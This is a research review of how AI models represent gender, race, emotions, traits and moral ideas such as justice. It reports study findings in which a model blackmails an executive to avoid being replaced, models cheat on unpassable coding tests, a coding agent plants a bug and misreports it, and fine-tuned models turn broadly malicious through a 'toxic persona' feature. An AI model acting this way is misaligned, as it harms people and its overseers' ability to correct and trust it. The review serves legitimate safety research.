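In *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color*, Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 50 pictures for each of 136 prompts. They converted the pictures to CLIP vectors and compared those for "a front-facing photo of a person" with the rest. The average cosine similarity was 0.64 with pictures of a man, 0.59 with pictures of a woman, and 0.41 with pictures of a person of nonbinary gender. It was 0.71 for a person from Europe, and just over 0.4 for people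 from Africa and Asia.

These averages don't measure how many of the pictures showed men. The gap between 0.64 and 0.59 is small and could depend partly on clothing or lighting. Ghosh and Caliskan acknowledge that CLIP's own biases could also affect the measurements. They also compared the pictures by eye, and their judgements largely agreed with the scores.

Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, examined the people in 3,200 pictures from two commercial generators, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and GPT Image 1.5. Each generator produced 400 pictures for each of four prompts. Face-analysis software labelled 95.9% of Gemini's people and 96.9% of GPT's as white. Gemini produced mostly women (93.7%), while GPT produced mostly men (70.6%).

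| Prompt (plus "photorealistic") | Men, GPT Image 1.5 | Men, Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |

The race labels are less precise than the percentages suggest. Gemini and GPT produced nearly the same share of "white" people for "a person", but about 71% of Gemini's pictures fell into the third-lightest of six skin-tone categories or a darker one, compared with about 6% of GPT's.

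GPT's results are also evidence against a single internal default. If all four prompts activated the same male concept of a person, they should produce similar shares of men, but the shares range from 27.5% to 99.2%. Each word may have its own associations. For instance, "human being" might evoke science illustrations and "someone" love songs.

### Female signals inside vision-language models

Outside researchers can't inspect the activations of these two generators, but they can inspect those of open vision-language models, which take in pictures and reply in text. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (May 2026), Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji gave four such models pictures of workers in 15 occupations whose faces were missing or hidden. Three of the models almost never mentioned gender when asked what the person was doing, but when the models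 were asked to guess "male" or "female", most answers were "male". The models called hairdressers male in 88–97% of cases, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only workers that all four models mostly called female.

To see what the models encoded, the researchers mapped the activation for each patch of a picture into the model's text-vector space. They then found the 20 nearest words from two equal lists of male and female terms and averaged them, counting each female word as $+1$ and each male word as $-1$. A patch with 14 female and 6 male neighbours scores $(14 - 6)/20 = 0.4$. A picture's score is the average over the 5% of patches with the strongest leaning.

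Firefighters scored male throughout the network. Florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers scored female in the middle layers, but the score fell sharply towards the end of the network, and the models mostly answered "male". No occupation had a male score but mostly "female" answers.

The middle-layer signal affects the answer. In Qwen2-VL, removing a gender direction at layer 16 cut "female" answers for nurses from 65% to 30%. Adding a female direction in the middle layers raised "female" answers for three occupations from about 22% to 100%, while a random vector of the same length had almost no effect. The samples were small, at 20 or 30 pictures per occupation.

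"Suppress" is a stronger claim, because male signals could appear to grow and female ones to shrink without anything acting on female signals in particular. This would happen if the scores of all pictures drifted towards male in the last layers. Pictures without people scored close to zero, which would count against this explanation if this is also true in the last layers. Marin-Llobet and colleagues haven't found the components that would do the suppressing. The pictures may also be a problem. They came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemini's image generator produced mostly women in Balestri's audit, so they may contain subtle feminine cues that the person who checked them missed. Such cues could explain some of the female signal for florists, but not the male answers.

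The answers were a poor guide to the activations, whatever happens in the last layers. The descriptions were neutral while the activations leaned male or female, and many of the guesses were male when the middle layers leaned female.

### From skewed pictures to a skewed concept

Balestri's results for GPT Image 1.5 could mean that the model represents a person as a white man, but they could also come from its training data, the way it samples, or later changes to the system.

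The training data may show more people of one kind. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled about 200 million people in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images. They labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, with the rest unclear or mixed. About 28% appeared white, and more than half had no clear race label. Men were therefore about 55% of the people with a clear gender label, and white people were a majority of those with a race label. The commercial generators were trained on other data, which would have to be much more lopsided than LAION to directly account for output showing 96% white people. If Gemini's training data resembled LAION, Gemini would have generated more men than women.

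Girrbach and colleagues also report that the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. For each of over 2,000 words such as "sailor", they counted how often captions containing the word accompanied pictures of women, then fitted a straight line to predict the models' gender bias from these counts. The fit shows which words the models associate more with men than others, but not whether the overall level of bias matches the data. If a generator drew women 20 percentage points less often than they appear in the data for every word, the line would still fit perfectly.

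Sampling can turn a mild preference into a strong one. Suppose that a diffusion model without guidance would draw equal numbers of men and women for an empty prompt, but 60 men for every 40 women for the prompt "a person", a ratio of 1.5 to 1. To a rough approximation, a guidance scale of 5 raises this ratio to the fifth power, or 7.6 to 1, so 88% of the pictures would show men even though the model's underlying concept is only slightly skewed.

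A Harvard undergraduate thesis by Gauri Sood offers some evidence for this kind of explanation. Harvard College's *Thesis Investigates AI-Image Bias* reports that, when prompted for "a human", GPT-Image-1 mostly produced young white men and Google's Nano Banana mostly produced young white women. The images became markedly more diverse with an adapted form of verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several possible answers and their probabilities. Sood concludes that the model has access to a wider range of people than it normally shows. This is plausible, though asking for several answers may itself encourage variety.

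*Later tuning* is the most natural explanation for Gemini's skew toward women. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male bias in the data, but could not check this. In the vision-language study, the female signal also fell in the late layers of a Qwen model without instruction tuning, though less sharply, so tuning seems to have made this drop steeper rather than caused it.

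A separate program may also change the prompt before the image model receives it. Urman and colleagues found that DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5 rewrite prompts, usually without telling the user. They compared the rewrites of 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", with rewrites of the same prompts for 31 combinations of language and place. The rewrites for the United States were closest to those with no place specified, so the United States was the closest to a default context. The rewritten prompts also produced more stereotyped pictures than the originals when given to two open image models that don't rewrite prompts. If GPT-Image-1.5 rewrote "someone" during Balestri's audit, the reversal from men to women could have happened in the rewrite, before the model generated an image.

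With an open image generator, researchers could test whether a skewed concept of "person" explains why most of the pictures show men. They could measure where the vector for "person" lies between those for "man" and "woman", but a vector closer to "man" wouldn't be enough evidence, because a generator may not use all of the text encoder's output. They would also have to move the vector to the midpoint, keep the sampling settings and the rest of the prompt the same, and count the men and women in the new pictures. If the numbers evened out for "a person", and the same edit also worked for "someone" and "a human being", a skewed concept would be the best explanation. If most of the pictures still showed men, the researchers could repeat the test with weaker guidance to see how much of the skew comes from sampling.

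## Emotions and character traits

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "My sister says she's fine, but she has checked the lock nine times tonight." The only *emotion word* in this message, "fine", is misleading. A careful reader would conclude that the sister is afraid, which makes fear an *attributed emotion*, one that belongs to a particular character at a particular moment. If she did this every night, anxiety would be a *trait*, a lasting tendency. Her experience as she checks the lock is a *felt state*.

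A language model could represent the word, the sister's fear and her anxious character without feeling anything. The experiments in this section study words, attributed emotions and traits, and none of them measures whether a model has feelings.

### From stories to emotion vectors

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, searched Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 for directions that correspond to 171 emotion words, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "docile". The model first wrote 12 stories for each word on each of 100 topics, 205,200 in all. The prompt banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so a story about a nervous character might describe him wiping his palms on his jeans.

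The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the residual stream from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. Each emotion's vector $v_e$ is the average for its own stories minus the average over all 171 emotions.

To remove differences unrelated to emotion, they also recorded activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main directions $p_k$ along which these varied. They took enough directions to cover half of the variance and subtracted each vector's projection onto them:

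$$v_e \leftarrow v_e - \sum_k (v_e \cdot p_k)\, p_k$$

Psychologists often arrange emotions by *valence* (how pleasant they are) and *arousal* (how intense they are), and the emotion vectors are arranged similarly. Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors differs most. The first component accounted for 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for 15% and separated serene or reflective emotions from angry or playful ones. Across 45 of the emotions, which people had rated in an earlier study, the first component had a correlation of 0.81 with valence and the second 0.66 with arousal. The researchers were not surprised, since even simple word vectors might show the same pattern.

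### Situations, not just vocabulary

A better test of the vectors changes the situation while keeping the wording almost the same. In one prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for help getting more. The dose is either 1,000 mg, which is safe, or 8,000 mg, which is dangerous. Early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions, but in late layers the "terrified" vector was more active for the higher dose, especially just before the model's answer. The user's stated mood and emotional vocabulary are the same in both versions, so they can't explain the difference.

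The vectors also apply to more than one character. When a text describes a calm person and an angry one, mentioning one of them again reactivates the vector for that person's emotion in the later layers. In a conversation, the vectors tend to reflect the user's emotion during the user's message and switch to the tone of the coming answer just before the model replies. Activations at that point had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for activations at the end of the user's message.

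Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting emotional state by training a classifier on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The classifier did well on new dialogues of the same kind, but in ordinary documents it activated most strongly on passages with little emotional content. The vectors therefore seem to represent whichever emotion matters for the next few words, although a lasting state could still exist in a form the classifier missed.

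### Steering preferences and conduct

To test whether the vectors affect what the model does, the researchers first measured its preferences among 64 activities, such as formatting data into tables or helping someone defraud elderly people. The model compared every pair of activities, in both orders, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Activities tended to score higher if they activated the "blissful" vector more strongly ($r = 0.71$) and lower if they activated the "hostile" vector more strongly ($r = -0.74$).

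Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity's description raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, while adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been level with another would then be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". The vectors clearly affect the model's choices. Because they were added to the description itself, they may have made the activity seem more pleasant or more hostile than it was, and did not necessarily put the model in a good or bad mood.

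The experiments on behaviour used much smaller changes, typically 5% of the usual length of the residual-stream vector. In one, the model played an AI email assistant at a fictional company that learns it is about to be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Adding the "desperate" vector raised this to 72%, and subtracting "calm" raised it to 66%. Subtracting "desperate" or adding "calm" reduced it to 0%. These trials used an early version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test so readily that it didn't blackmail anyone.

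Adding either the "happy" or the "sad" vector made blackmail rarer, so neither unpleasantness in general nor the disturbance from adding any vector explains the effect of "desperate". Adding "angry" made blackmail more common at low strength but less common at high strength, when the model sometimes exposed the affair to the whole company, giving up its leverage.

The same two vectors affected cheating on seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. As the researchers went from subtracting "desperate" to adding it, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70%. The same change with "calm" lowered it from about 65% to 10%. The model's written reasoning sometimes looked composed even when "desperate" was causing it to cheat. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a shorter account of the study, therefore suggests monitoring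 the vectors as an early warning of misconduct.

Steering toward pleasant emotions could also cause problems. In another test, a user believed their paintings predicted the future. The unsteered model politely disagreed, but when steered toward "loving", it told the user to paint with intention "instead of fearing your gift".

### Replications and the objection about stories

*Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, used 171,000 stories written by a Gemini model. As in Anthropic's study, the main axis was valence. This held at all 11 layers examined, with valence accounting for 32–39% of the variance. The second axis ran from stubborn and vengeful to serene and nostalgic, an imperfect match for arousal. The difference from Anthropic's study may be partly one of labelling, since Sonnet's second axis also had serene emotions at one end and angry ones at the other.

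The replication's steering results match the original study's only in direction. Gemma blackmailed the executive in 86% of trials without steering, 89% with "desperate" added, 91% with "calm" subtracted and 82% with "calm" added. With 100 trials per condition, chance would typically produce differences of about 5 percentage points. The replication is good evidence for the valence axis but weak evidence that the vectors control behaviour in Gemma.

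A more basic objection is that all these vectors come from stories written by AI models, so they may reflect stock ways of depicting emotion, such as sweaty palms and racing hearts. *AIPsy-Affect* (2026) quotes the Anthropic researchers' own warning that vectors from such stories may favour stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion. As a check, Sofroniew and colleagues extracted a second set of vectors from dialogues, though a model wrote these too. On average, one set explained 66% of the variance in the other's activations on the same texts.

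van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, tested the objection more directly by having each of two models write a set of stories and then running both sets through both models. The table shows the highest correlation with human ratings at any layer.

| Model studied | Model that wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
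| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

Valence hardly depended on which model wrote the stories, but both models showed a much stronger arousal axis with Gemma's stories, perhaps because those stories varied more in intensity.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated Anthropic's procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a model with no assistant training, using new stories written by Claude. The valence correlation was 0.72, so this structure doesn't require assistant training. The correlation was already 0.48 in the token vectors before the first layer, so vocabulary accounts for part of the valence axis even when the stories avoid emotion words. The corresponding correlation for arousal was only 0.18.

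Hollowell also measured the vectors' activations on ordinary documents. About half of the vectors activated most strongly on a number, a punctuation mark, a space or a function word, compared with 66% of random directions. The surrounding passages were usually emotional, so the vectors can be used to find emotional passages, but they don't reliably show which word carries the emotion.

Directions taken from human writing also contain emotional information. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for eight emotions from 7,417 online comments that people had labelled. A probe given only the strengths of these eight directions could tell positive tweets from negative ones with 89–91% accuracy in two small Qwen models. Removing the directions reduced the models' own accuracy by 1.1 to 2.4 percentage points more than removing random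 ones did, but on film reviews the extra loss was not significant.

The objection is therefore strongest against the arousal axis, which changes with the stories, and weaker against valence. It also can't easily explain the Tylenol result, because a vector that represented only sweaty palms and racing hearts would be unlikely to respond to a dose.

### Persona vectors

A *persona vector* represents a trait such as sycophancy. It comes from the model's own answers, unlike emotion vectors, which come from what characters go through in a story. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025, with a method that needs only a short description of the trait to start.

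A language model turns the description into opposing system prompts, which are instructions given before a conversation. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used five pairs of prompts for each of 240 traits. In an example from *Neural Transparency* (2025), the negative prompt instructed the model to respond "with detachment" and dismiss the other person's feelings as irrelevant. The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt. *Persona Matters* (2026) used 20 questions per trait and kept only answers that a judge model scored at least 50 out of 100 for showing the intended behaviour and for coherence. The persona vector is the difference of means between the answers that show the trait and those that show its opposite.

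Both groups follow an instruction to behave in a certain way. This avoids a weakness of the fear-of-marriage set, in which only one half had to play a role. Which model writes the prompts seems to matter little. *PERSONA* (2026) used several models and found that the resulting vectors steered Llama-3-8B well.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence of lasting traits than prompting a model to be rude, because fine-tuning changes the model's weights. According to *Knowingly Wrong* (2026), the original study found that models showed a trait more strongly after fine-tuning when the fine-tuning had moved their activations further along the trait's persona vector. Chen and colleagues therefore proposed projecting training data onto the vectors to find harmful examples before training.

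### The toxic persona feature

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its character much more broadly than intended. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on insecure code, an effect known as *emergent misalignment*. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for ways to make money quickly. Training on correct advice did not have this effect.

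To find what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on GPT-4o's activations. They ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original model with each feature and kept the ten that caused the most misconduct.

The strongest of these was the *toxic persona* feature. In ordinary text, it responds mainly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misbehave like a comic villain, and subtracting it made the fine-tuned models behave better. Several of the other nine features were related to sarcasm.

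The researchers had selected the feature for its effect on misconduct, so the steering result alone is less impressive than it sounds. However, the feature also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Its activation had already risen when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the models showed any misconduct on the test questions. Misconduct appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code.

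Wang and colleagues think that GPT-4o learned many kinds of character, including villains, from its original training text. Villains are more likely to give bad advice, so strengthening that character is an easy way to fit the new examples, but it also makes other villainous behaviour more likely. The toxic persona can't be the whole explanation, though, because steering with it produced more illegal suggestions but no more of the factual errors that the model had been trained to make. One of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors.

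Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested the causal claim while training a single model with 14 billion parameters. Removing a group of persona directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misconduct from 27.7% of answers to zero, while removing random directions changed nothing. This fits the villain account, but the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the intervention may have blocked the learning itself and not just its spread to other behaviour.

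OpenAI also found that fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced misconduct to 0.1% in a model that had learned from insecure code. This may not have removed the misalignment completely. *Knowingly Wrong* describes later work in which models given harmless fine-tuning no longer showed misalignment on general tests but still showed it on prompts that resembled the original bad data.

### Representing an emotion and feeling one

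Sofroniew and colleagues say that Claude has "functional emotions", by which they mean patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by internal emotion concepts. They don't claim that Claude feels emotions. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) explains why steering can't settle whether it does. A model needs a concept of fear to predict what frightened people write, so changing that concept should change its output whether or not it feels fear. The fear it represents may also be a fictional character's or the user's.

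In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) object even to calling Claude's emotions "functional". In people, fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and they see no such changes in Claude. They also argue that because brain activity during the same emotion varies between people and occasions, a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like a learned concept than an emotion. This second argument is weaker than it seems, because averaging over 1,200 stories yields one vector per emotion however much the stories differ.

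Goldenberg and Gross's point about attention can be tested in a transformer, because its attention depends on its activations. In the experiments on unknown entities, for example, some heads attended less to a name when the unknown-entity direction was strong. Researchers could add the "afraid" vector while a model reads a long report that mentions one danger among many dull details, and measure whether attention shifts to the danger and stays there for the rest of the task. If it did, the vector would do part of what Goldenberg and Gross require of an emotion, but the experiment wouldn't show that the model felt afraid.

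## Justice and other moral ideas

People use the word "justice" for a judge's title, the legal system, fair distribution, desert (getting what one deserves) and a personal virtue. A detector for each sense would have to respond to something different, and the word itself need not appear:

| Sense | What a detector has to respond to | Example without the word |
|---|---|---|
| A judge's title | The name or office of a particular judge | "Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent." |
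| The legal system | Courts, police, prisons and their procedures | "The bailiff called the next defendant." |
| Fair distribution | Who gets what, compared with what each person has a claim to | "Two of the three brothers shared the cake." |
| Desert | Whether a reward or punishment fits what someone did | "The man who had poisoned the well died of thirst." |
| A personal virtue | A lasting tendency to treat people fairly | "She refereed her own son's matches, and neither side ever complained." |

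A list of names and legal terms could detect two senses of "justice", the judge's title and the legal system, fairly well. Detecting the other senses requires combining facts from different parts of a passage. No word in the cake example signals unfairness, and the example would no longer be unfair if the third brother hated cake. The senses can also conflict, as when a court follows every rule and convicts an innocent man.

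Detecting that justice is at issue is different from detecting that something is just. A detector for the topic of justice should respond to both fair and unfair divisions of goods, while a detector for just treatment should respond only to the fair ones.

### One feature with three labels

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features, has three automatic labels for one feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B. GPT-4o-mini described it as "concepts and terminology related to justice and legal systems", Gemini 2.0 Flash as the word "Justice" and its capitalisations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as "justice and justice system". The feature is one of 16,384 in a dictionary for layer 28 of the model's 42 layers. It is active on 0.189% of tokens, which would be about 6,000 of the 3.1 million in the site's sample.

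The ten tokens whose scores the feature raises most include "justice" in several capitalisations, the Spanish "justicia" and two code fragments, but not "court" or "fair". This fits the capitalisation label best. However, the list shows only how the feature affects the output, and a feature that makes the model write "justice" could respond to many kinds of input. The method behind both Gemini labels uses these tokens as well as activating text, which may be why Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the capitalisation label.

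Four kinds of sentence would tell the labels apart:

| Input | The word "Justice" | Legal terminology | Justice and the justice system |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The photo doesn't do the curtains justice." | active | silent | silent |
| "The bailiff called the next defendant." | silent | active | active |
| "The lessee shall indemnify the lessor." | silent | active | silent |
| "The foreman docked her pay for his own mistake." | silent | silent | active |

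Researchers would need perhaps 50 sentences of each kind. They should record the feature's highest activation anywhere in a sentence, because a sentence without the word has no obvious token to check. They should also test the feature on text that stops just before the word, such as "She works for the US Department of". If the feature is active on "of", it may make the model more likely to write "Justice" next, which none of the labels covers.

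### Moral content or the word "morally"

Neuronpedia lists no results from such a test, but Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, ran a similar one on other features that had looked moral. They wrote pairs of short phrases differing in only a few words. In one moral pair, someone comforts or mocks a crying child. Other pairs involve prudence, manners, taste or evidence, such as greeting or avoiding the host of a party. Descriptive pairs, such as a harvest after steady rain or severe drought, involve no conduct to judge. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing the intended categories, and the researchers kept 227 pairs on which at least four agreed with the intended reading. They then added either "is morally" or just "is" to each phrase and had fourteen models complete it.

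Liga and colleagues had selected the features from 14 SAE dictionaries for Llama and Qwen models because the features distinguished moral from neutral prompts. When phrases ended in "morally", the features were 70–99% as active on descriptive phrases as on moral ones. For example, "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally" activated them strongly. Removing "morally" reduced their activation on moral phrases to 1–33% of its previous level. Replacing it with "ethically" produced about four-fifths of the original activation, and replacing it with "logically" produced about a third.

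These features mostly respond to a word, so the capitalisation label is a reasonable guess for the Gemma feature too. But the dictionaries captured little of the difference between the two phrases in a pair, so the models may represent moral content in ways the features miss.

The attention heads behind the models' verdicts responded to more than the word. To measure a head's effect on a pair, the researchers patched that head's output from the better phrase into the worse one. They recorded the resulting change $e_{ih}$ in how positive the model's next word was likely to be, for pair $i$ and head $h$. Some pairs produce larger changes in every head, so the researchers converted each change into a share of the total:

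$$\text{share}_{ih} = \frac{|e_{ih}|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{ih'}|}$$

They then examined the ten heads in each model that had seemed most related to morality in earlier tests on separate pairs. These heads' share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on pairs about other norms, was 1.00 with "morally" (97.5% confidence interval 0.92–1.07) and 0.90 without it. A ratio well above 1 would suggest that the heads specialise in morality. The heads also matter for text that the researchers didn't write. On 400 scenarios from an existing benchmark, ETHICS, removing them eliminated 37–39% of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1–3% for ten random heads.

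The models can nevertheless distinguish moral matters from others. When completing a phrase followed by "is a matter of", they favoured the annotators' category 81–92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They usually gave moral words a higher probability for driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt than without fastening one's own. In eight of the models, the researchers removed a direction for moral words found with the Jacobian lens. This weakened moral preferences by 2–11% in seven of the eight and had less effect, or none, on other preferences. The models therefore seem to detect that a matter is moral, but they judge it mostly with parts that they also use to judge manners and prudence.

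### Fairness as a moral foundation

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced *representation engineering*, an early method for finding directions for abstract ideas. Abdelwahab and colleagues describe it as prompting a model to identify a named concept in each example, then taking the main direction along which the activations vary. Liga and colleagues' results suggest a risk that a prompt naming morality could produce a direction for the word rather than the idea.

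Newer studies use scenarios sorted by *Moral Foundations Theory*, a psychological theory that traces moral judgement to several distinct concerns. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity in 14 models, with about 200 scenarios for each. To isolate what is moral about a foundation, they subtracted the average activation for breaches of social convention, such as bad manners.

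On Reddit posts that people had labelled, each direction separated posts about its foundation from comparison posts in all seven models without instruction tuning, but sometimes only slightly. The lowest reported AUC at each model's best layer was 0.55, which means that a post about the foundation would score higher than a comparison post 55% of the time.

The steering results were more consistent. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, adding more of a foundation's direction almost linearly raised the model's score for that foundation on a psychological questionnaire. For fairness, this shows that the direction makes a model agree more with statements that value fairness, but not that it makes the model better at recognising unfair treatment.

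Fairness is also hard to treat as one category, because recent versions of moral foundations theory split it into equality and proportionality. Paying two colleagues the same bonus satisfies equality but violates proportionality if one of them did all the work. A single fairness vector averages over both ideas.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained probes for six moral foundations, including liberty, and compared their directions. In a model with about a billion parameters, the average cosine similarity between the directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts such as tense and topic. The moral directions therefore have something in common, but it could be emotional charge, since moral sentences are often more upsetting than neutral ones and the study did not control for this difference. The fairness direction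 was slightly closer to loyalty and authority (0.29 each) than to care (0.26) or liberty (0.24), although moral foundations theory groups fairness with care and liberty.

### Legal factors and constitutional principles

Legal concepts should be easier to test because lawyers have written definitions for many of them. Zhang and Ashley (2026), in *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, used 26 factors that matter in trade-secret disputes, such as whether the owner took security measures. They generated 7,893 short passages and trained linear probes on three models' activations. For every factor, the probes ranked passages with the factor above those without it almost perfectly (AUC 0.998–1.000).

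A classifier that only counted words and word pairs did nearly as well, so these results don't show that the models represent anything beyond the wording. The list of factors could be used to build a harder test. One factor applies when a product can be reverse-engineered, and another when the defendant actually did so. Word counts would be much less useful for telling apart passages that differ only on this point.

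Another experiment used 49 landmark cases from the US Supreme Court. Claude Opus 4.5 scored how much each opinion relied on five principles, including free expression and due process. Open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then read the facts and legal question of each case, and a linear regression predicted the scores from the models' activations at the last token. In instruction-tuned models other than Qwen 2.5 32B, this regression beat regressions on shuffled scores more than 99% of the time. In models without instruction tuning, it mostly failed to beat them reliably.

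The prompt named all five principles, and a model could recognise famous cases such as *Roe v. Wade* from the facts and recall the opinion. Steering also gave erratic results in Gemma 2 27B. Adding a principle's direction made the principle appear in 11 of 25 opinions that had not mentioned it. Subtracting the direction removed the principle from five opinions but made it more prominent in seven.

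### Training on reflections

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* provides stronger evidence that moral concepts influence behaviour, though it concerns honesty rather than justice. The researchers took 10,000 tasks that Claude Haiku 4.5 had partly completed and added a question to each, such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" The model answered with 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution for Claude in its context. The researchers then trained the model to produce the same answers without the principles.

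The model was not asked to reflect in the two tests that followed. One test used 27 transcripts in which a coding agent failed to find a bug and planted one itself. The model had to write a progress report, and a grader scored it from 0 for admitting the fabrication to 1 for presenting the bug as real. The other test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to deceive the user, for instance by exaggerating legal risks to increase fees.

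After training, the Jacobian lens showed many more words such as "ethical", "honest" and "integrity" while the model read these prompts. The researchers removed the directions for such words and repeated both tests. The table gives the average dishonesty scores.

| Test | Original model | Original, words removed | Trained model | Trained, words removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted bugs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
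| Deceptive role-plays | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

On the planted bugs, removing the words reduced the trained model's advantage from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement depended on them. In the role-plays, both models became more deceptive, and the advantage shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, so most of what training added there seems to lie outside these directions.

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the planted-bug result, because the original model's score didn't change. Removing an equal number of unrelated words from the trained model would still be a useful control. The removed words also seem to have included "reflection" and "constitution", so part of the effect could come from the vocabulary of the training answers rather than from moral concepts.

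### Rival theories of justice

People disagree about what justice requires, even though they can usually agree on whether a progress report is honest. The philosopher John Rawls allowed social inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities benefit the worst-off most. Robert Nozick held that any distribution, however unequal, is just if people acquired and exchanged their property without violating anyone's rights.

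Asghari and Biały, in *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, tested whether seven models could apply these theories to an unfamiliar case. They described a world of sentient shapes in which those with fewer angles can join the ruling council more easily, and asked the models how to make it just according to each philosopher. They graded the answers themselves and judged that five models fully applied Rawls's theory and four applied Nozick's. Qwen2.5-7B attributed Rawls's principles to Nozick. The models date from 2024, so current ones would probably do better. Even a perfect answer would show only that a model can apply a theory on request, not which theory guides its judgements when nobody names a philosopher.

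Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested how models divide resources against several fairness standards, including *envy-freeness*, which means that nobody prefers another person's share to their own. If two heirs want the same piano, giving it to one of them is envy-free only if that heir compensates the other. The models failed to use money to reduce inequality in this way, and their choices didn't match people's preferences. Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, found that models tended to prefer stricter fairness constraints than people did but also behaved more selfishly. The models' judgements changed with how the researchers presented the information.

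### From a direction to a concept of justice

Suppose researchers find a direction that separates just from unjust cases. To conclude that the model represents justice, they need four premises:

1. The examples have correct labels, so the direction really separates just cases from unjust ones.
2. The direction tracks justice itself, and not something that usually accompanies it.
3. The direction also works for kinds of justice that were not in the examples.
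4. The model uses the direction when it judges whether something is just.

A farmer leaves his farm to his four children in equal shares, although only one of them worked on it. The will is just if justice requires equal shares, but unjust if it requires giving people what they deserve. Nozick would consider it just if the farmer rightfully owned the farm.

Nobody can label this will as just or unjust without taking a side, and the studies above tend to exclude such cases. Liga and colleagues dropped pairs on which too many annotators disagreed with the intended reading, and Yu and colleagues kept only Reddit posts with a single, high-confidence label. All three principles give the same verdict on an easy case, such as stealing from a poor neighbour, so high accuracy on such cases can't show which principle a direction follows. Adding two more wills would help distinguish the principles,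 because each gives a different pattern of verdicts across the three wills. If the farmer left everything to the child who worked, the will would be unjust under equality but not under desert. If he left everything to an idle favourite, it would be unjust under both, but Nozick would still accept it.

Even if people agree on the labels, the direction might track goodness in general rather than justice. Liga and colleagues built a direction from pairs about prudence, manners, taste and evidence, and adding it made all 14 models' evaluations of moral and descriptive phrases more favourable too. Researchers could test for this with just but unpleasant cases, such as a deserved prison sentence, and pleasant but unjust ones, such as a councillor's cousin getting a flat ahead of the queue. Similarly, if the direction favours the equal will, it may only be responding to the positive word "equal",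 so the prompt should say "a quarter each" instead.

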